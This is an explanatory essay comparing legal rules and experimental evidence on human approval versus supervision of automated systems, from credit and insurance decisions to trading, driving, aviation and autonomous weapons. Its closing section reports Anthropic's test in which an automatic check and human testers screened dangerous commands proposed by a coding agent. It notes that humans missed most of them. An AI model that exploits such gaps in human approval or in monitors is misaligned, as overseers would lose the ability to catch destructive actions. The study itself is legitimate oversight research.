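Article 22 of the GDPR applies to favourable decisions as well as refusals, if their effects are significant. Other laws require human involvement only when a decision goes against the person. Article 11 of the EU's 2016 directive on police data, reproduced in *Automated individual decision-making* (2020), partly takes this approach. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

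Britain's new rules for police data apply only to automated decisions with adverse effects. The police can withhold the usual safeguards, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The automated decision can take effect in the meantime.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation.

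Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older and disabled people, has a similar federal rule. If an insurer expects to refuse a request wholly or partly because the care isn't medically necessary, a doctor or other appropriate professional with expertise in the relevant field of medicine must review it before the insurer issues the decision. Insurers may use algorithms to help with these decisions, but must base each one on the individual patient's circumstances.

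Laws that require human review only of proposed refusals save reviewers' time. If an insurer's software proposes to refuse 200 of 2,000 requests a day and each review takes 15 minutes, about seven doctors can review the refusals, whereas reviewing all the requests would take about 71.

How much these laws protect people depends on how broadly they define an adverse decision. If a law only bars insurers from denying care automatically, their software could still postpone requests or approve a cheaper treatment instead. California's law covers delays and modifications as well as denials. But laws that apply only to adverse decisions don't protect people from favourable ones that turn out badly, such as a loan that the borrower can't repay.

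The table compares the main rules by who has to act and when.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Someone at the organisation with real influence over the outcome | Beforehand, or on request if an exception applies |
| UK rules since 2026 | The same | The same | Usually on request afterwards |
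| Canada's directive | Impact level III or IV | A person | Beforehand |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | A match from remote biometric identification | Two trained people with authority | Before anyone acts on the match |
| California's SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care as not medically necessary | A licensed doctor or other competent, licensed professional | Beforehand |
| Medicare Advantage | An expected full or partial refusal on medical grounds | A doctor or other professional with relevant expertise | Beforehand |

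### The objection that people miss the errors

All these laws assume that the person will notice at least some of the software's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output.

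Green would require the agency first to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. He would also let the public examine both before the agency adopts the system. This amounts to measuring the detection rate in the earlier cost formulas before relying on it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper describes common assumptions about reviewers, such as that they have the authority to disagree, know when to intervene and are not influenced by the software's recommendation, and gives cases in which these assumptions did not hold.

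Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the result, so the system formally had human oversight, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to disagree. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

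The Polish case shows why a legal power to change a decision may achieve little. Advisers have to justify overriding the algorithm but not accepting its result. A wrong override is also the adviser's own mistake, while an error she accepted looks like the system's.

The EDPS concludes that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should presume that the process is automated and arrange its oversight accordingly. This resembles the SCHUFA judgment, but it is advice about design rather than a reading of Article 22, since the document doesn't offer a legal interpretation.

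These cases show that human review can fail, but experiments are better evidence of how often it does. The EDPS still treats human oversight as one safeguard among several. Its later checklist (EDPS, 2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and lighter arrangements elsewhere.

### Accountability and the right to appeal

Defenders of these laws can concede that reviewers miss many errors and still argue that a decision is legitimate partly because a responsible person made it. Someone refused a benefit can ask the official for her reasons, and a court can examine whether she followed the law.

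Salgado-Criado doubts that accountability requires a person to approve each automated decision. If a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company may be liable even though nobody approved the lift's movements. A law can likewise make a bank liable for its software's refusals without requiring an officer to review each one. He also cites the criticism that oversight can provide a scapegoat. An officer who has two minutes for each case and cannot see the underlying data would take the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching.

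The reply therefore works only if the person has real power over the outcome. It is a stronger argument for requiring authority, training and time than for requiring approval itself.

The argument from appeals is stronger, because an appeal adds information. Suppose the software refuses a loan because it has confused the applicant with someone of the same name. An officer who reviews the file beforehand sees a consistent record of unpaid debts and has no reason to object, but the applicant knows the debts aren't hers. Human intervention after the decision can therefore correct an error that approval would have missed, provided the applicant learns why the bank refused her. This is why the gap in explanations mattered so much in the SCHUFA case.

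However, appeals help only the people who make them. In an invented example, 30 of the bank's 300 daily refusals are wrong. If officers review every refusal and catch 60% of the errors, they correct 18 a day. If the bank relies on appeals instead, and one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals, reviewers who correct 80% of these cases fix only two or three a day. Three-quarters of the wrongly refused applicants would have to appeal for appeals to correct as many errors as full review.

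An appeal also comes too late to prevent some harms. A loan applicant who wins an appeal after two weeks can usually still take out the loan, but a patient who needed treatment within days may suffer lasting harm from the delay. That risk is a better reason for California's rule on health coverage than a belief that doctors rarely make mistakes.

### Whether the review happens in substance

A statute cannot show whether reviewers actually consider their cases. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined this in recruitment, speaking to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO's key finding was that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions for part of the process. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that many of these employers had described their tools as supporting human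 decisions.

An employer can make this mistake without meaning to evade the law. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a manager carefully reads the top 50 applications. She makes a real decision about each of those, but the software alone has rejected the other 450. The 30 employers are too few to show how common such arrangements are across the country, but the ICO's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

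The ICO wants organisations to record how a person took part in each decision, but these records are of limited help to a regulator. A log can prove that an officer opened a file at 10:14 and pressed "refuse" at 10:16, but not that she considered the case in between. Very short times are more revealing. Insurance doctors have reportedly rejected claims within seconds, too quickly for anyone to have read the file.

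A regulator could learn more by testing reviewers with deliberately wrong cases, like the forged invoices in the payment example. If an officer approved 48 of 50 wrong refusals, that would be good evidence that her review made little difference. Her bank could still meet the formal conditions of the laws described here, which require reviewers to have authority, training and access to data but set no minimum detection rate.

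## Rules that prescribe supervision or automatic action in markets, transport and weapons

An insurer can wait for a doctor to review a proposed refusal to cover a treatment, because the review takes minutes and the treatment is usually days away. There isn't time for such a review when a share-trading program places an order or a missile is incoming. For actions like these, regulators often require an automatic check or a person who watches and can intervene. In one case they require the person to follow the machine's instructions. Lack of time explains many but not all of these rules.

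### Automatic limits and kill switches in financial markets

Many investors use software that sends orders to an exchange through a broker. Before 2010, some American brokers let customers send orders under the broker's name without checking them first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, or give others that access.

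The broker must check orders before they reach the market, and according to a legal summary on JD Supra, these checks must be automated. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011) requires them to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer can't loosen them. The daily limit that the payment company's bank enforces protects the company in the same way.

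The checks apply both to orders that traders enter by hand and to orders that computers generate. SEC staff cite speed as a reason for the checks, because errors in automated processes "can rapidly compound". Suppose a fund's software sends 1,000 orders a second and a trader needs five seconds to check each one. The fund would need 5,000 traders to keep up, and the price that prompted an order might no longer be available by the time someone approved it.

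Under the rule, people approve the system of controls. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The European Union puts more weight on supervision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) governs firms that trade by algorithm and requires different controls for different risks. Some controls apply before an order goes out and others after the trade. Staff also monitor trading as it happens, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of disorderly trading or a breach of the firm's limits. The firm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue to which it is connected.

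A kill switch isn't enough without automatic limits. Suppose a fault makes the fund's software buy shares, at 1,000 orders a second and £5,000 an order. The alert arrives after five seconds, and the trader needs another 20 to understand it and use the kill switch. By then the software has sent 25,000 orders worth £125 million. The kill switch cancels the orders that haven't gone through, but the fund owns the shares it has already bought and must sell them at whatever price it can get. An automatic limit of £10 million would have stopped the buying after two seconds, before the alert arrived.

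The supervisor is still useful for problems that the limits don't catch, such as software that stays within every limit but places and cancels orders erratically.

The EU regulation requires human approval at two points. If the firm's controls block an order and the firm still wants to send it, the risk managers must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. In both cases trading has already stopped, so the firm can wait for a person to decide.

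Neither rule ensures that the limits are sensible, because the broker or trading firm chooses them. A limit of £500 million would not have helped the fund in the example. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force in 2012, when faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market.

### Lane changes that the driver confirms and lane changes that the car starts

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries apply. UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches. UNECE (2024) places them at level 2 of the scale published by the engineering body SAE. At this level, the system does part of the driving, and the driver does the rest and supervises the system.

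Under the older UN Regulation 79, a car could change lanes by itself only when the driver commanded it, for example with the indicator. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) created separate rules for more capable systems and took effect on 22 September 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. The regulation distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver confirms from those that the system initiates. When the driver has to confirm, the car proposes to overtake a lorry, for example, and stays in its lane until she agrees. When the system initiates the manoeuvre, the car pulls out by itself, and she has to steer or brake if she objects. The difference between the two is the step from level 5 to levels 6 and 7 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale.

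UNECE has moved steadily from requiring drivers to approve manoeuvres towards having them supervise. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) records a December 2024 proposal, since adopted, that allowed system-initiated manoeuvres and let cars skip some requests for drivers to put their hands on the wheel. In January 2026, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a UNECE working party endorsed rules that let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, including in towns. The endorsement was not final, because a parent body adopts the rules that the working party prepares.

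Speed doesn't explain this change the way it explains the market rules. A driver who takes four seconds to confirm that she wants to overtake arrives four seconds later, or misses a gap and waits for another. In the earlier cost formula, the cost of delay, w, is close to zero, while a collision at 120 km/h can't be undone, so the delay looks small compared with the harm that confirmation could prevent.

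UNECE said the original regulation was meant to fill a regulatory gap and to allow a variety of assistance features under technologically neutral rules. Automation bias is also an argument against requiring confirmation, since a driver who has confirmed 50 safe lane changes may confirm the next without looking. But having to confirm may prompt her to check the mirror. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, calls the technology that the new rules permit "risky".

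Regulators had little experience to go on when they began to relax the requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists, among its 2024 documents, a paper on how the driver is to know what the system can do, which a human-factors group presented at a workshop that September. According to the 2025 list from the same source, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked for experience from systems already in use or in development a month after the proposal to allow system-initiated manoeuvres.

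As drivers confirm less, the rules rely more on the car to check that they are paying attention. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a March 2026 draft that revises how a car detects a disengaged driver, the criteria for judging whether the driver is looking at the road, and what the car does if the driver is unavailable. A camera can detect where drivers are looking, but not whether they have understood what they see. Supervision without such checks can fail, as it did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

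UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems that do all the driving on suitable motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. The driver doesn't have to watch the road, but she must be ready to take over when the system requests it. If she doesn't respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver's approval.

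The driver under Regulation 157 is therefore neither an approver nor a supervisor. Because she may be reading her email, the manufacturer has to show that the car can drive safely until she takes over. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer can rely on the driver to notice hazards the system misses, and she has much less time to do so.

### Collision avoidance in the air and on the railways

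Large passenger aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two equipped aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend, usually less than 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet. In most aircraft, a pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand.

International rules now require pilots to follow an instruction from the aircraft's collision avoidance system immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. The pilots may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilots report that the conflict is over.

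The priority between controller and collision-avoidance system was less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian jet's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo aircraft's system issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

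German investigators found that the published rules for the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, rewrote its procedures the next year to make the priority explicit.

The rule exists partly because the machine reacts faster and partly because the two aircraft's systems choose their manoeuvres together, so each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows theirs. Controllers generally can't see these instructions on their screens and learn of them when a pilot reports one. Even an excellent controller could therefore give the wrong order, not knowing what the other aircraft was about to do. Letting each crew choose between the controller and the system would bring back the confusion at Überlingen, even if both crews chose carefully.

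American train drivers remain in charge, but federal law requires an automatic backup on some main lines. In 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress then required positive train control on main lines that carry regular passenger services or certain very dangerous chemicals. The system must prevent collisions between trains and derailments caused by speeding. It must also stop trains from entering areas where people are working on the track or passing through a switch left in the wrong position.

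An onboard computer continually calculates the distance the train needs to stop. A train travelling at 125 km/h that slows by half a metre per second every second needs about 1.2 km. The computer warns the driver before the train reaches that distance from a red signal. It applies the brakes only if she doesn't, and it does not need her permission.

Requiring the driver's approval would defeat the purpose, because the system is meant to act when the driver has missed a signal, and a driver who has missed a signal may well miss a request for approval too. An automatic stop is also an easier choice for a train than for an aircraft, since a stationary train is usually safe and a needless stop delays passengers but rarely hurts them.

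Congress did not base this rule on a comparison of expected costs. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, estimated that the system would cost far more than the accidents it was likely to prevent. A railway making its own calculation might have kept relying on its drivers, but the law removed that option.

### What the American directive on autonomous weapons requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on weapons that can act by themselves. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it substantially in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so the directive's own definitions matter a lot.

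The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* separates weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile guided to a ship its operator chose, engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

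The directive requires all of these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a human must approve every attack, although people often read it that way. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, corrected that misreading by pointing out that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

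The wording allows human judgment to come before the decision to fire each shot. For example, a commander might switch on a defensive gun for six hours, in one stretch of sea, against objects that approach above a certain speed. She decides where, when and at what the gun may fire, but doesn't approve individual shots. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that human judgment did not require manual control of the weapon.

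Even in the semi-autonomous category, an operator need not approve each engagement. The operator can select a group of ten vehicles at once, and the weapons then attack them one after another.

The directive's main safeguard for autonomous weapons is a senior review, in which high-ranking Pentagon officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before the forces use it. This is approval of a system, like the chief executive's certificate for a broker's controls. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the exemptions from this review, which include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and their personnel against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, the enemy fires more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one.

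Suppose radar detects 20 missiles 15 km away, all flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 50 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception, she can approve at most five, and at least 15 missiles get through. Under supervision, the system fires at all 20 while she watches for a mistake. She has little time to spot one, so safety depends heavily on the limits people set beforehand.

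The exemption from review is narrow, but it has grown. The Department of Defense previously limited it to defending installations and vehicles with people in them, and barred exempt weapons from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version limits it to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but adds the defence of drones and robotic vehicles. Skipping a review is harder to justify for protecting a drone than for protecting a crew. Limiting targets to equipment also does not keep people safe, because equipment includes piloted aircraft, such as the allied planes that American Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

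A weapon exempt from review by senior officials must still meet the directive's other requirements, including the one on human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for continuing to allow waivers of the review and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

It is also unclear how much effect the review has had. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either the forces had been cautious about autonomy and proposed no weapon that met the conditions for review, or the department had bypassed the safeguard by waiving the review, which the deputy secretary can do in cases of "urgent military need".

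### The dispute over the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The stated reason was to keep pace with the rapid development of AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported.

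Military doctrine was already moving towards supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, describes revised Pentagon guidance on choosing targets, approved in April without public announcement. The guidance describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a human initiates actions, and foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas.

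The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the reply could both be accurate, because the doctrine is about the future and the Pentagon was describing current practice. But the Pentagon didn't define "critical" or commit to keeping this arrangement.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace. In a letter first reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks to American and allied forces if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Gallego treats the directive as a protection for soldiers as well as civilians.

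Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft US defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapon would have to give them adequate data and keep a record of how it selected targets. These are conditions for good supervision, and none requires a person to approve each attack. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

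As its one exception, the draft bans the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't ban AI from helping to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but a separate bill would.

Others disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The 2026 CSIS paper proposes that the definition include the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike. If such software proposes 200 targets and an officer approves each in 15 seconds, the missile that follows is semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, although the software did most of the selecting. If the software counted as a weapon, the Pentagon would have to examine how that work is divided between the officer and the software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions rather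 than replace them.

A supplier can also impose limits through its contracts. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to the Arms Control Association, the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then took coercive action against it.

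Supervision requires someone to monitor the system, whatever the directive says. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but a team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system can't yet say who will notice when it goes wrong.

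### When the rules drop approval, and where similar dangers get different rules

The table compares the rules by what happens when the person does nothing.

| Rule | The person's role | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Sets limits and certifies the controls | The software rejects orders outside the limits and sends the rest |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Monitors trading and can cancel all unexecuted orders | Trading continues within the automatic limits |
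| UN Regulation 171, confirmed manoeuvre | Approves each manoeuvre | The car stays in its lane |
| UN Regulation 171, system-initiated manoeuvre | Supervises | The car changes lanes |
| UN Regulation 157 | Takes over when asked | The car brings itself to a halt |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Carries out the instruction | In most aircraft, nothing happens and the danger remains |
| Positive train control | Drives the train | The train brakes automatically |
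| US Directive 3000.09, operator-supervised weapon | Supervises and can stop an engagement | The weapon engages the targets it selects |

Regulators most readily accept automatic action when a person would be too slow and the action is fairly harmless, such as rejecting an order or stopping a train. They accept automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors for the same reasons. Missile defence is a harder case because both waiting and firing at the wrong object are dangerous. The American directive keeps an operator who can intervene in such systems, although she may have only seconds to act.

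In several of these fields, human approval has moved to an earlier stage. A broker's managers set its trading limits, and a commander decides where a weapon may operate. An organisation can do the same with its own software, but people must then foresee the conditions in which it will act, whereas someone approving a single action can look at the actual situation.

Similar dangers can fall under different rules. Two cars can travel at the same speed on the same motorway, one under Regulation 171, which requires the driver to watch the road, and the other under Regulation 157, which lets the driver look away. Which regulation applies depends on what the manufacturer has shown its system can do alone. The United States applies neither regulation; carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard determines whether the driver or the car must start a lane change.

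Countries also differ on whether they allow supervision for lethal decisions. The defence company interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* considered it unlawful under its national law, while the American directive permits it. Both countries have the same amount of time to stop a missile, so the difference comes from which decisions each is willing to let a machine make.

Nuclear rules in the United States show how much it matters whether the worse error is acting needlessly or failing to act. Federal regulation requires a reactor's protection system to act automatically, while the Senate draft would forbid an automated system to decide on a nuclear launch. A needless reactor shutdown means the owner loses some electricity output, but nobody can reverse a mistaken nuclear strike.

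## Experiments on what approvers and supervisors catch

A law can require an approver or a supervisor, but it can't ensure that they notice errors. Few experiments compare how much people notice under approval and supervision. Much of the evidence therefore comes from tests of only one of the two, or from research on automation in general.

### Pilots and drone operators

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested approval with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent a series of clearances (instructions such as a change of height or route). The pilot could refuse what the automated systems proposed. Every descent contained a conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or step in.

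Some of the conflicts were goal conflicts, in which the instruction itself was wrong. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. Others were implementation conflicts, in which the automation did more than the pilot expected, did less, or acted in an unexpected way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the machine go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how this can happen when a pilot changes the landing runway in the flight computer. Some computers then also delete all the height restrictions for the approach. The pilot checks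 that the new runway is there, and has no reason to look for a deletion she didn't ask for. Payment software could cause the same problem if it paid an invoice and also changed the supplier's stored bank details, because a clerk who checked only the amount would approve both.

Trust also affected detection. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. Telling reviewers to be suspicious of the software may therefore not make them better at checking it.

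Automatic data entry can also make errors harder to notice. Olson's 2001 review describes a simulator study in which some pilots had a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, so they didn't have to read the new height to type it in. They were less likely than the others to notice a clearance to "descend" to a height above them. When the aircraft climbed instead, they reacted late or wrongly, for example by looking for a fault in the autopilot.

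Olson and Sarter tested pilots only under approval, and supervisors might have missed even more. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared approval and supervision with manual control. Twelve people each directed one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft in search of targets. In the supervision condition, the software acted on its own advice unless the operator objected. The advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, but the researchers didn't tell them which kind they had.

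Approval had some clear performance advantages over both supervision and manual control. This is the most direct experimental evidence in its favour, but it comes from only twelve people, none of whom directed more than four aircraft. With more aircraft, decisions could queue as the payment clerk's transfers did, and approval could lose its advantage.

Supervisors also have to decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods had air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would manage the exceptions. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but one who waits for better evidence may have to take over in the middle of an emergency.

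Other duties also affect how many errors a supervisor catches. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine. The participants missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the engine was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. Supervisors may therefore miss more errors if a company gives them other work to save money.

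### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Many researchers expect a trade-off in which more automation improves results while it works but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the main evidence for it, their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, of which Onnasch was the lead author. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

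The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated these ranks with people's performance. A correlation of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse performance. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 after the automation broke down and people had to take over. More automation also tended to leave people less aware of what the system was doing.

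The effect looked much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also recommends or chooses an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured that performance, so the figure is weak evidence by itself.

If the pattern is real, it affects approval as well as supervision, because under both the software has already chosen the action and the person only accepts it or intervenes. A bank would then be safer if its software gathered and summarised the evidence on each loan and left the decision to the officer, although this would take more of her time than pressing "approve".

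The meta-analysis has two further limits. It measured how well people did a task by hand after the automation stopped, which is a different skill from noticing when a working system proposes something wrong. Also, all but four of the experiments used students as participants.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the trade-off among licensed nuclear operators, who followed realistic procedures in a full plant simulator with different amounts of automation. More automation increased their awareness of the situation, whereas the trade-off predicts a decrease. The study found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure. The paper advises caution in applying results from simple tasks to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex systems differ in kind,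 so experimental data can't reliably predict how people will perform in a complex one.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a fair test. The automation was a computerised guide that helped the crews carry out procedures. In the failure scenario, a valve in the plant failed to close while the guide kept working, so a better guide might well have helped. The study also didn't measure routine performance, and its test of awareness asked operators which readings were important rather than what the readings were. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest they felt more "out of the loop" as automation increased.

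The objection about the valve is persuasive, because the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. But the meta-analysis is still limited because few of its participants were professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces remains an open question. The nuclear study is still useful to an organisation whose automation is reliable and whose main danger lies elsewhere, such as a payment department where the software keeps working correctly while the clerk deals with a bank that has lost a transfer.

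### A dangerous command among routine ones

The largest recent test of approvers comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command. In auto mode, an automatic check reviews commands instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the check blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

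Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

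The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The table shows how their decisions overlapped.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having a person approve whatever the check let through would have raised the number of blocked commands in this experiment only from 937 to 943. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16. People and the check therefore tended to miss the same commands. Correlated errors like these also made a second payment approver less valuable than she first appeared.

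Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer had to assume such a decline, which this experiment measured. Fatigue may not explain all of it, though. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start.

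Anthropic sells the product and has a commercial interest in showing that users don't need to approve every command. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistaken approval would have had no consequences for them. A programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully, or less carefully because nobody would be evaluating her. Anthropic's usage records show that real users approve nearly every prompt, but not how many of those prompts were dangerous.

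Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check or the testers blocked in the experiment. These false alarms matter because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate the full downside of either.

The experiment also did not test supervision, since it had no group of people who watched the agent work and could stop it. The results show that an automatic check can catch far more clearly dangerous commands than inattentive approvers do, but they do not show whether supervisors would catch more than approvers. Harm that looks like ordinary work, such as a small change that corrupts a customer's records, might be hard for both the check and a person to catch. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

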